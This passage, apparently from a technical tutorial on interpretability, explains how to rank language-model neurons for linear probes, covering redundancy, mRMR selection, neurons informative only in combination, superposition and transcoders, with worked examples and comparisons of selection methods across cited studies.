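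Suppose neuron A is the on/off neuron from the earlier mutual-information example, which is on for 80% of the French texts and 20% of the others and scores 0.28 bits. If neuron B is an exact copy, it also scores 0.28 bits but adds nothing to what A provides. If B has the same rates but makes its errors independently of A within each class, the pair carries 0.46 bits, so B adds 0.18. This is less than B's own score because two neurons that both follow the label partly repeat each other, even when their errors are unrelated. Kontoyiannis and Lucena point out in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels* that a second observation that is independent of the first given the label never adds more information than it provides alone.

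Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, break down the contribution of a new variable further:

$$I(Y;B\,|\,A) = I(Y;B) - I(A;B) + I(A;B\,|\,Y)$$

The middle term is the overlap between the two neurons across all texts, and the last is their overlap within the classes. For the exact copy, the sum is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0. For the neuron with independent errors, it is 0.28 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.18. When the last term is larger than the middle one, $B$ adds more than its own score. The next section covers this case.

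### Five similar neurons or two different ones

If activations follow bell curves, we can calculate how much redundancy costs in accuracy. Suppose $k$ neurons all have the same standardised difference $d$, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ within the classes. The neurons are interchangeable, so the best linear probe gives them equal weight, which amounts to averaging their standardised activations. The class means of this average still differ by $d$, but its variance within the classes is

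$$\frac{1}{k^2}\bigl[k + k(k-1)\rho\bigr] = \frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives the squared separation of the whole set:

$$D^2 = \frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With equal classes, the probe classifies a share $\Phi(D/2)$ of the texts correctly. For neurons with a $d$ of 1.5, the accuracies are:

| Number of neurons | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
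|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% | 81% | 78% |
| 5 | 95% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 98% | 85% | 78% |
| No limit | 100% | 99% | 86% | 79% |

At a correlation of 0.9, using five neurons instead of one raises the accuracy only from about 77% to 78%. The five are equivalent to 5/4.6, or 1.09, independent neurons. Adding more can never raise this number above $1/\rho$, which is 1.11 here.

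Suppose the layer also contains a weaker neuron with a $d$ of 1 that is independent of the other five within the classes. A filter ranks it sixth and leaves it out of the top five. But the squared separations of independent neurons add up, so this neuron and any one of the five have a $D^2$ of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 and an accuracy of about 82%, both higher than for the filter's five. Once we have one of the strong neurons, a second raises $D^2$ by only 0.12, while the weaker neuron raises it by 1.

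The same denominator appears when the label is continuous, such as a rating. Kontoyiannis and Lucena consider a normally distributed signal with a variance of 1 and two noisy observations of it. Each observation has noise of variance $N$, and the two share a fraction $r^2$ of that noise. Together they carry

$$\tfrac12\ln\left[1+\frac{2}{N(1+r^2)}\right]\ \text{nats}$$

about the signal. Here $r^2$ is the correlation between the noises, so $1+r^2$ corresponds to $1+(k-1)\rho$ for two neurons. When $N$ is 1, the pair carries 0.55 nats if the noises are separate and 0.35 if they are identical, which is no more than a single observation carries.

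### Independent errors are not enough

Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, showed that the best pair of measurements need not consist of the two best single measurements, even when the measurements are independent given the class. Ranking neurons one at a time can therefore miss the best pair even when the neurons make their errors independently.

A made-up layer of four on/off neurons shows how this can happen. Two "broad" neurons are on for 80% of French texts and 20% of other texts. Two "strict" neurons are on for 45% of French texts and no other texts. The four neurons are independent of one another within each class, and the classes are equal in size.

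| Neurons used | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| One broad | 80% |
| One strict | 72.5% |
| Two broad | 80% |
| One broad and one strict | 84.5% |
| Two strict | 84.9% |

The mean difference, correlation, AUROC and mutual information all rank the broad neurons first, so the top two are the worst pair. A second broad neuron never improves the best guess, because it either agrees with the first or leaves the evidence exactly balanced. A second strict neuron detects 45% of the French texts that the first one missed, without any false alarms.

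This is consistent with the earlier result that ranking by $d^2$ is optimal for a linear discriminant when neurons don't vary together. That result is about the separation $D$, which determines accuracy for bell curves with equal spread but not for on/off neurons like these.

The problem remains when neurons' activations are normally distributed but correlated. In later joint work, Cover proved that subsets of jointly normal measurements can fall in any order when ranked by error, provided that adding a measurement never increases the error. So no procedure that selects measurements in sequence without examining every subset can guarantee the best set of $k$.

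### When duplicates are useful

Neurons that look redundant can still improve a probe by averaging out noise. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example with two variables whose class averages are −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent errors within each class. Averaging the variables leaves the gap between the classes at 2 but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt2$, so the separation rises from 2 to 2.83 and the accuracy from 84% to 92%. If the variables were perfectly correlated within the classes, averaging would gain nothing. These two cases correspond to $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1$ in the formula for $D^2$.

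The two useful variables have a correlation of 0.5 across all the examples only because both follow the label. To judge whether a neuron is redundant, we should therefore calculate its correlations with other neurons separately within each class. Discarding neurons based on their overall correlation could remove some that would have reduced the noise.

Even exact duplicates are worth keeping when the aim is to find everything involved, as with the disease genes earlier. If the next step is to switch off the French neurons, a list with only one of the five similar neurons could leave the other four active. A univariate filter suits this purpose better than a method designed to remove redundancy.

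Clustering is a compromise that replaces a group of similar variables with the group's average, as Guyon and Elisseeff describe. For the five equally correlated neurons, the average is also the best linear combination, so the probe loses nothing by using one column instead of five. The researcher can still report all five neurons, but because the average includes all of them, the probe depends on more than $k$ neurons.

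### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

The smallest change to a univariate ranking that takes account of redundancy is a penalty for resembling the neurons already selected. Peng and colleagues proposed such a method in 2005, called minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, or mRMR. It first selects the neuron with the most mutual information with the label. At each later step, if $S$ is the set selected so far, it adds the neuron with the highest value of

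$$I(Y;X_j) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} I(X_s;X_j)$$

The first term is the neuron's relevance, which is its ordinary filter score. The second is its average mutual information with the selected neurons.

Take three on/off neurons and equal classes. Neuron 1 is on for 80% of French texts and 20% of others. Neuron 2 copies neuron 1 except on a random 5% of texts, where it does the opposite. Neuron 3 is on for 70% of French texts and 30% of others, and is independent of neuron 1 within the classes. The filter ranks them 1, 2, 3. After mRMR selects neuron 1, the scores for the next step are:

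| Candidate | Relevance (bits) | Overlap with neuron 1 (bits) | mRMR score | What it really adds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 0.22 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

So mRMR correctly selects neuron 3. The score for neuron 2 is too low because, as Brown and colleagues explain, mRMR omits the last term in their breakdown, the overlap within the classes. For neuron 2 that term is 0.49 bits, and adding it would raise the score to zero. For neuron 3 the term is zero, so the mRMR score is exact.

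Averaging the penalty causes the opposite error as the set grows. Suppose the layer has many neurons like neuron 3, all independent of one another within each class. After neuron 1, mRMR selects seven of them. The strong overlap between neurons 1 and 2 is then only one of eight terms in the average, and neuron 2 scores 0.103 against 0.097 for another neuron like neuron 3. mRMR therefore selects neuron 2 ninth, although it is a near-copy of neuron 1 and still adds nothing. Brown and colleagues describe a general tendency for mRMR to move towards ranking by relevance alone as the selected set grows.

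One alternative they discuss, conditional mutual information maximisation, scores each candidate by the smallest value of $I(Y;X_j\,|\,X_s)$ over the selected neurons $X_s$. This avoids the dilution, because neuron 2 scores zero once neuron 1 is selected.

Most of the computation in mRMR goes into the pairwise terms. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, a filter calculates one score per neuron. To select 100 neurons, mRMR also needs about 1.6 million pairwise scores, if we keep running totals and compare each newly selected neuron only with those that remain. That is far fewer than the 134 million pairs in the layer, but calculating them is slow if each score requires estimating mutual information.

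A faster version measures relevance with the F-statistic and redundancy with the correlation between neurons. In *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods*, Zhao, Anand and Wang (2019) tested several versions on marketing data from Uber. On a dataset with 1,300 variables and 100,000 users, selecting the top 30 variables took 43 minutes with the original formula and 31 seconds with F-statistics and correlations.

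With these measures, we should divide the relevance by the redundancy rather than subtract one from the other, because F can be in the hundreds while a correlation can't exceed 1. With 1,000 texts, F is 411 for neuron 2 and 190 for neuron 3, and their correlations with neuron 1 are 0.9 and 0.24. Subtracting the correlations barely changes the scores, so neuron 2 stays ahead, but dividing by them gives 456 and 792, which puts neuron 3 ahead. We should also use the absolute correlation, since a strong negative correlation makes a neuron as redundant as an equally strong positive one.

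Zhao and colleagues simulated 70 variables, 40 of which were combinations of ten informative ones. A logistic regression on five variables had an AUROC of 0.727 with division and 0.716 with subtraction. With 15 variables, the AUROCs were 0.739 and 0.737. Removing redundancy helped most when the model could use only a few variables.

### Selected neurons against random ones

In language models, the evidence for redundancy comes mostly from comparing selected neurons with random ones. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) looked for neurons whose activity at the end of a question predicts whether the model will answer it falsely. They subtract the gate's weighted sum from each neuron's activation, then multiply the mean difference by the length of the neuron's output vector. Apart from the subtraction, this score is like the product described earlier. For each of three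 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked neurons from all layers using 8,000 examples of simple factual questions, half of them answered correctly.

They then trained linear probes on the selected neurons using two other datasets, TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test for common misconceptions. At seven set sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, they compared the top-ranked neurons with 250 random sets. Each random set had the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, so the selected neurons couldn't do better just because they came from better layers.

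| Model | Budgets at which selected neurons beat the random average on TriviaQA | The same on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | All | Up to 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | None |
| Llama 3 8B | All | Up to 128, by a small margin |

On TriviaQA, the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. The result for Qwen on TruthfulQA may be due more to the change of dataset than to redundancy, since neurons that predict errors about simple facts do not necessarily predict belief in misconceptions.

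With much larger sets, the advantage disappeared even on the kind of questions used for the ranking. Derogar Odolou and colleagues selected roughly 4,000 neurons, as many as the residual stream has coordinates, and compared them with 50 random draws from all layers. Probes on the selected neurons had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in the three models, while those on the random neurons averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. The ranking was still informative, because probes on the lowest-ranked neurons performed close to chance. Probes on neurons with high variance but scores in the lower half did little better, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.60.

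The formula for $D^2$ shows how random neurons can catch up. For a small set, $D^2$ depends mainly on $d$, but for a large one it approaches $d^2/\rho$. Suppose the selected neurons have a $d$ of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.3 within the classes, while random neurons have a $d$ of only 0.2 but a correlation of 0.03. These made-up values give the following AUROCs:

| Number of neurons | Selected | Random |
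|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Probe performance plateaus as more of the top-ranked neurons are added. On TriviaQA, the best results came from 512 neurons in Mistral and 256 in the other two models. Most of the top neurons were in the later layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many of these carry overlapping information. This explanation fits their finding that, in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the best probe came from a ranking restricted to the first half or three quarters of the layers. However, they don't report how correlated the selected neurons are, so the evidence for overlap is indirect. Random sets of neurons could also catch up simply because weak signals are spread over many neurons.

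Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026). They ranked the neurons in a single layer by how far each one's AUROC was from 0.5. In four models, the selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly when there were fewer than about 50, and the two converged by about 300. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was within 0.01 of that for the selected neurons in every model. AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so an unsuitable choice of scale can't explain why selection stops helping.

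Redundancy remains even when neurons are chosen jointly. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) selected neurons with an L1-penalised classifier and compared them with random subsets over 30 draws. Even very small random subsets predicted whether a sentence was grammatical better than chance, and the gap between selected and random neurons widened as the number of neurons fell.

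Experiments that switch neurons off can test for redundancy more directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. In the six layers that contain them, the researchers switched off all other feed-forward neurons except those that are always active. They then tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, using KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones.

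One neuron in layer 14 kept the divergence below 0.5 when paired with any of four of the other five neurons. Several neurons could therefore substitute for one another, although they contributed unequally. The researchers call this "redundant voting" and found that its extent varied between groups of neurons.

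## Neurons that are informative only together

A redundant neuron adds less to a probe than its individual score suggests, but other neurons can add more. Even a neuron that scores exactly zero can improve a probe when combined with other neurons, yet a univariate filter puts it at the bottom of the list.

### A neuron that cancels another's noise

Suppose neuron A responds to both French and formal language. It averages 1 on French texts and 0 on others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, so its $d$ is 1. Neuron B responds only to formality, and the French texts are no more formal than the rest. It averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and its correlation with A within each class is 0.8.

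B's activations follow the same distribution in both classes, so its mean difference, correlation and Fisher score are zero, its AUROC is 0.5, and even its mutual information with the label is zero. No other score based only on B's activations and the labels could do better.

B is still useful because it shows how much of A's activation comes from formality. Take a text on which A outputs 1.2 and B outputs 1.5. With A alone, the best cut-off is 0.5, so we would label the text French. But B's value implies that formality contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is all of A's activation, so we should label the text as not French.

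Subtracting 0.8 times B from A leaves the gap between the class means at 1 but reduces the variance within each class from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6, so $d$ rises to 1.67. If the activations are normally distributed and the classes are equal in size, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

B adds about 0.15 nats of information to A's 0.11. In the breakdown by Brown and colleagues, this is B's own score (0), minus its overlap with A across all texts (0.36 nats), plus their overlap within the classes (0.51 nats).

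### The part of the formula that a filter ignores

When activations follow bell curves with the same covariances in both classes, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the list of mean differences, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between neurons everywhere else. The squared separation that the probe achieves is $D^2 = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. For A and B,

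$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.78\\ -2.22\end{pmatrix}$$

B's weight is −0.8 times A's, which matches the subtraction above. The mean difference uses only $\Delta$, and the standardised scores also use the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Neither uses the covariances, which are the only reason B's weight is nonzero.

For two neurons with standardised differences $d_1$ and $d_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ within the classes, adding the second to the first raises $D^2$ by

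$$\frac{(d_2 - \rho\,d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second neuron adds nothing when $d_2 = \rho\,d_1$, which is the difference we would expect if that neuron were related to French only through its correlation with A. The table shows what different neurons would add to A if each had a correlation of 0.8 with it.

| $d$ of the second neuron | Increase in $D^2$ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
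| 0.4 | 0.44 | 73% |
| 0 | 1.78 | 80% |
| −0.4 | 4.00 | 87% |

A filter would select the neuron with a $d$ of 0.8, the only one of the four that doesn't help. Combining neurons with good scores can also improve accuracy in this way. Two neurons that each have a $d$ of 1.5 together reach 86% accuracy if they are independent within the classes, but 93% if their correlation is −0.5, because their errors then partly cancel.

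The gain from adding a neuron like B depends heavily on its correlation with A. With a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.8, adding B would raise the accuracy only from 69% to 70%. But seven neurons that each have a score of zero and a correlation of 0.3 with A, and are uncorrelated with one another, would together account for 63% of A's variance and raise the accuracy to 79%.

We can't simply calculate $\Sigma^{-1}$ for a whole layer. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains a covariance for every pair of neurons, and it has no inverse if there are fewer texts than neurons. Methods that use the inverse have to add a penalty or restrict themselves to fewer neurons. A filter avoids the problem by ignoring the covariances.

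A simpler way to find B is to fit a probe to A first and then score the remaining neurons against its errors. B has no correlation with the label, but it has a correlation of −0.36 with the errors of the best straight-line prediction from A.

Whether a ranking should include B depends on what the ranking is for. B improves a French detector but doesn't respond to French, so a filter correctly leaves it off a list of neurons that do. The probe's weight for B is 80% as large as its weight for A, which misleadingly suggests that B responds to French.

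### Exclusive-or

In the second case, the label is positive when exactly one of two on/off neurons is on, a rule called exclusive-or. Neither neuron alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Negative |
| Off | On | Positive |
| On | Off | Positive |
| On | On | Negative |

If the four combinations are equally common, each neuron is on for half of the positives and half of the negatives. Each neuron therefore scores zero on all three measures, but the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, the maximum for a balanced binary label.

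A linear probe can't fully use this information either. Both mean differences are zero, so $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is zero. Logistic regression also gives zero weights, because the derivatives of the loss are zero there and the loss has only one minimum. We could set the weights by hand to get three of the four combinations right, for example by predicting "positive" unless both neurons are off, but no linear rule gets all four right. Looking at the errors of a probe on neuron 1 doesn't help, because they are unrelated to neuron 2.

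A filter followed by logistic regression therefore performs no worse here than logistic regression on the whole layer, but it does perform worse than a nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network.

Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products of variables when we suspect that the variables depend on one another. The product of these two neurons is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. It has a correlation of −0.58 with the label, so a filter would detect it. A linear probe with the product as a third column can then predict the label perfectly, because the label is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. But a layer of 16,384 neurons has about 134 million such products.

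The language model's own later layers are nonlinear, so they could use an exclusive-or. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron can detect that two features are both present by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which equals their product for on/off inputs. If the model needs the concept, a later layer might therefore represent it in a form that a filter can detect, which is a good reason to rank neurons in several layers.

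Sometimes the exclusive-or comes from the choice of label. Gurnee and colleagues describe research on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. At first, researchers could recover the colours of the pieces only with nonlinear probes. Later work found that linear probes were enough if the label was whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece is black if it belongs to that player and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn (or its opposite, depending on which colour is positive). The model represented ownership linearly, but the earlier probes had been trained to predict colour.

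### Superposition

Both examples are made up, so they don't show how often real language models need several neurons to express one concept. The main theoretical reason to expect models to need several is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the layer represents as a direction in the space of activations. If there are more features than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several features on average, and the model may use a combination of neurons for each feature.

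A layer of 100 on/off neurons can recognise 4,950 two-word phrases if each phrase activates a different pair of neurons. Suppose every token completes one of these phrases and the phrases are all equally common. "Social security" is the only phrase that activates both neuron 1 and neuron 2.

Neuron 1 also takes part in 98 other phrases, so only one in 99 of its activations is for "social security". But it is on for only 2% of the tokens that complete other phrases. Its mean difference is 0.98 and its AUROC is 0.99. Neuron 2 has the same scores, and the other 98 neurons have mean differences of −0.02.

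A filter therefore ranks the correct two neurons first. Each alone removes 41% of the uncertainty about the label, and together they remove all of it, more than the sum of their separate scores. Superposition makes a single neuron a poor detector, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the neuron's score to zero.

The arrangement works because only one phrase can end at any token. If two phrases could end at the same token, one might activate neuron 1 and the other neuron 2, and the layer would falsely detect "social security". Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason models might use superposition for word sequences in particular.

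The compound-word neurons described earlier show a similar pattern. Three of them, all in the same layer, responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. But when the researchers added the three activations, the totals for "social security" were almost completely separate from those for every other combination of tokens they observed.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons are more meaningful than any other set of axes by comparing how well neurons and random mixtures of them predict the compound words in four early layers of Pythia 1B. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, so that each new column was a random weighted sum of all the neurons. They took the 100 columns with the largest mean differences and trained a one-column probe on each. The best 50 neurons outperformed the best 50 mixtures, averaged over five random matrices.

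Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the 50 also did well. As Gurnee and colleagues let a probe use more neurons, its loss fell steadily until it reached a certain number of neurons, then levelled off. They suggest this number might indicate how many neurons the model uses for the compound word.

A concept that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "athlete" could be a union of neurons for different sports, while "living female soccer player" could be an intersection of neurons for living people, women and soccer. We can recognise a union like this one by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. Intersections are harder to distinguish from superposition.

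A filter can detect the neurons in both cases. If "living", "female" and "soccer player" are independent and each applies to half the people in a dataset, each neuron is on for all the positives and 43% of the negatives, a mean difference of 0.57. With exclusive-or, however, turning on a neuron makes the label positive for some inputs and negative for others, and these effects cancel.

### A signal spread over a thousand neurons

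Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that detects falsehoods, using a dataset of true and false statements. Probes with few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They think the probe detected a pattern of confusion caused by unexpected statements, rather than falsehood itself.

The improvement may have stopped at 1,024 neurons because only that many per layer passed the initial mean-difference filter, not because of a property of the model. The filter would probably have removed neurons like B, so we also can't tell whether a smaller set chosen jointly would have done as well.

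The result also doesn't show that the neurons were informative only together. If each class follows a bell curve, 90% accuracy requires a $D$ of 2.56. If 1,024 neurons were independent within the classes and equally good, each would need a $d$ of only 0.08. A filter can detect such neurons in principle, but with 1,000 texts the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so many of them would rank below neurons that had no connection to the concept. Keeping only the few top-ranked neurons would lose most of the signal.

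### Neurons compared with learned features

Transcoders offer another way to test whether concepts exist only as combinations of neurons. A transcoder is a learned replacement for a feed-forward layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder can have 262,000 features in place of 10,240 neurons. If most concepts existed only as combinations of neurons, we would expect probes to work much better on the transcoder's features than on the neurons.

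*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds no such advantage overall. Across eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neurons did as well as or better than transcoder features on the 113 probing tasks. The researchers had split the neurons by sign and kept only the strongest activations for each token. The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently the compound-word tasks from Gurnee and colleagues.

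The researchers then tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The transcoders again did better than the neurons, although the neurons still had a mean AUROC of 0.988. But the text that activated each selected neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, that text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. In the layer of 100 neurons, neuron 1 has an AUROC of 0.99 even though only one of its 99 phrases is "social security". With random tokens as negatives, an AUROC of 0.988 means that a random token outranks an occurrence of the phrase 1.2% of the time. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, about 1,200 of the other tokens will outrank it on average. As with the paper-title neuron earlier, a high score doesn't show that a neuron is specific to a rare concept.

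One of the models tested, Gemma 4 26B A4B, did better, with the selected neuron activating most strongly on the phrase in 20.1% of cases. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token.

The same study gives an example with a simpler concept, the color red. When Gemma 3 4B predicts the translation of the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22 that also respond to other things. The transcoder has features that respond specifically to red, each combining two to four neurons. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations, because many transcoder features that don't match a single neuron change when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start.

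Features that match a neuron are rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B but account for over half of all feature activations from the middle of the model onwards. Gurnee and colleagues similarly concluded from the weights of Pythia models that superposition is strongest in the first quarter of the layers. Scoring neurons one at a time is therefore probably less informative in early layers.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder latents. They used this result to trace circuits, the groups of components that produce a particular output.

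### Does each neuron have one main job?

Some researchers now think the field exaggerated superposition. Cammarata's informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

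The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations we include. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures develop when a neuron extends from one input to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

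Tigges and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were mixed. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts for each token raised its loss by only 2.9%.

That figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. The model uses many neurons at once, even if each one is easy to describe.

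Even if each neuron has one main job, there also may not be a neuron for every concept. Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3, which has 5 million neurons, probably stores information about more people than that. Cammarata found that smaller image models have neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model has several neurons. We should therefore expect a filter to find neurons for a broad concept like French more easily than for a particular person or phrase. For a narrow concept, the top-ranked neurons may each have a clear job that is broader than the concept being labeled.

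Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A ranking could therefore find understandable pieces of a fact without finding one neuron that represents the whole fact.

Their work also suggests that some neurons look mixed only because we label the input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. If the label is "about computer security", activating on the Gospel texts lowers the neuron's score, but if the label is "the next word is John", activating on either kind of text raises it. Cammarata similarly found that the Titanic neuron's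 apparently unrelated activations often predicted that the next word would be "boat". Gurnee and colleagues had already suggested probing for properties of the output, which requires no change to the scores.

Individual neurons can also be useful without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by looking at the text that activates them, automated descriptions of them and their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have done better because they combined information or just because they had labels, so the gap doesn't measure how much single neurons miss.

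None of this evidence shows how common neurons like B are. B detects only formality, so an audit would count it as a clean neuron, but its score in a filter for French would be zero. To measure how much a filter loses by ignoring such neurons, we have to compare the neurons it selects with those selected by a method that considers neurons jointly and can choose from the whole layer.

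## Accuracy and cost compared with other selection methods

Probes on the neurons with the largest mean differences are almost as accurate as probes on neurons that much slower methods select, at least for up to eight neurons. But the main evidence for this comes from a comparison in which the slower methods could choose only from neurons with large mean differences. The advantage in speed and memory is more certain, since computing the mean differences takes one pass over the data and a few megabytes of memory.

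### Six methods on seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five selection methods and random selection on over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method selected one to eight neurons per concept in every layer. The researchers then trained a logistic probe on those neurons and calculated its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on new examples. The table shows the F1 score in the best layer, averaged over models and concepts.

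| Neurons used (k) | Mean difference | F-statistic | Mutual information | Weights of an L1 probe | Optimal subset search | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.629 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.663 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.712 |
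| 6 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.729 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.755 |
| Time in seconds | 0.29 | 0.30 | 32.2 | 7.8 | 53.0 | 0.26 |

When selecting a single neuron, no method does better than the mean difference, and the L1 probe scores 0.014 lower. The L1 probe overtakes the mean difference at three neurons and the optimal search at six, and at eight it scores 0.016 higher than the mean difference. Five neurons chosen by the L1 probe predict the concepts as well as the eight neurons with the largest mean differences.

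The L1 probe performs relatively poorly with few neurons because its weights reflect what each neuron contributes alongside hundreds of others. The neuron with the largest weight is not necessarily the best one to use alone.

The optimal search trains a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with at most $k$ nonzero weights. It fits the classifier to one set of $k$ neurons and uses the result to calculate a lower bound on the loss of every other set. It then fits the classifier to the set with the lowest bound and calculates more bounds from the result. The search has found the best set once no untested set has a bound below the lowest loss so far.

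This guarantee covers only the loss on the training data, for one strength of an added penalty on large weights. Gurnee and colleagues often had to make that penalty fairly strong for the search to finish quickly. The "optimal" single neuron can therefore score lower on new examples than the one with the largest mean difference, and it does, by 0.001.

The scores for random neurons look high partly because they are F1 scores. A probe that labels everything positive has an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the examples are positive and 0.67 if half are. Reporting the best layer also raises the scores, because a random selection gets up to 32 attempts.

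Random selection scores no neurons, so its 0.26 seconds presumably went to training and testing the probes. Calculating the mean differences would then add only about 0.04 seconds. If each time in the table covers one concept in one layer, 100 concepts in all 146 layers of the seven models would take about 1.2 hours with the mean difference, 32 hours with the L1 probe, 5.5 days with mutual information and 9 days with the optimal search.

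### What the initial filter leaves out

All these methods chose from the 1,024 neurons per layer that passed the mean-difference filter. That is half of each layer in the smallest Pythia model but only a sixteenth in the largest. The optimal search chose from only the top 50 neurons and had a 60-second limit, which it often reached for larger $k$.

The table therefore compares ways of choosing among neurons that already rank highly by mean difference. If the filter removed a neuron that was useless alone but valuable in combination, no method could have selected it. The random neurons presumably also came from the top 1,024, which would make them a stronger baseline than random neurons from the whole layer.

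The smaller pool also helps explain how the L1 probe could beat an optimal search. Fifty neurons form 537 million sets of eight, while 1,024 form about 3 × 10¹⁹. The L1 probe could also use neurons ranked 51st to 1,024th, and its small lead suggests that some of them were useful. The time limit may also have reduced the search's accuracy.

The figure of 0.016 is a low estimate of what joint selection can gain with eight neurons. Gurnee and colleagues consider the mean difference the best choice when speed matters, and they recommend the optimal search for anyone who needs a formal guarantee. To cover many values of $k$, they suggest adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights and retrains on the smaller set. Halving the set each time from 1,024 neurons to one takes 11 probes and gives a selection at each size.

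### Separating the ranking from the classifier

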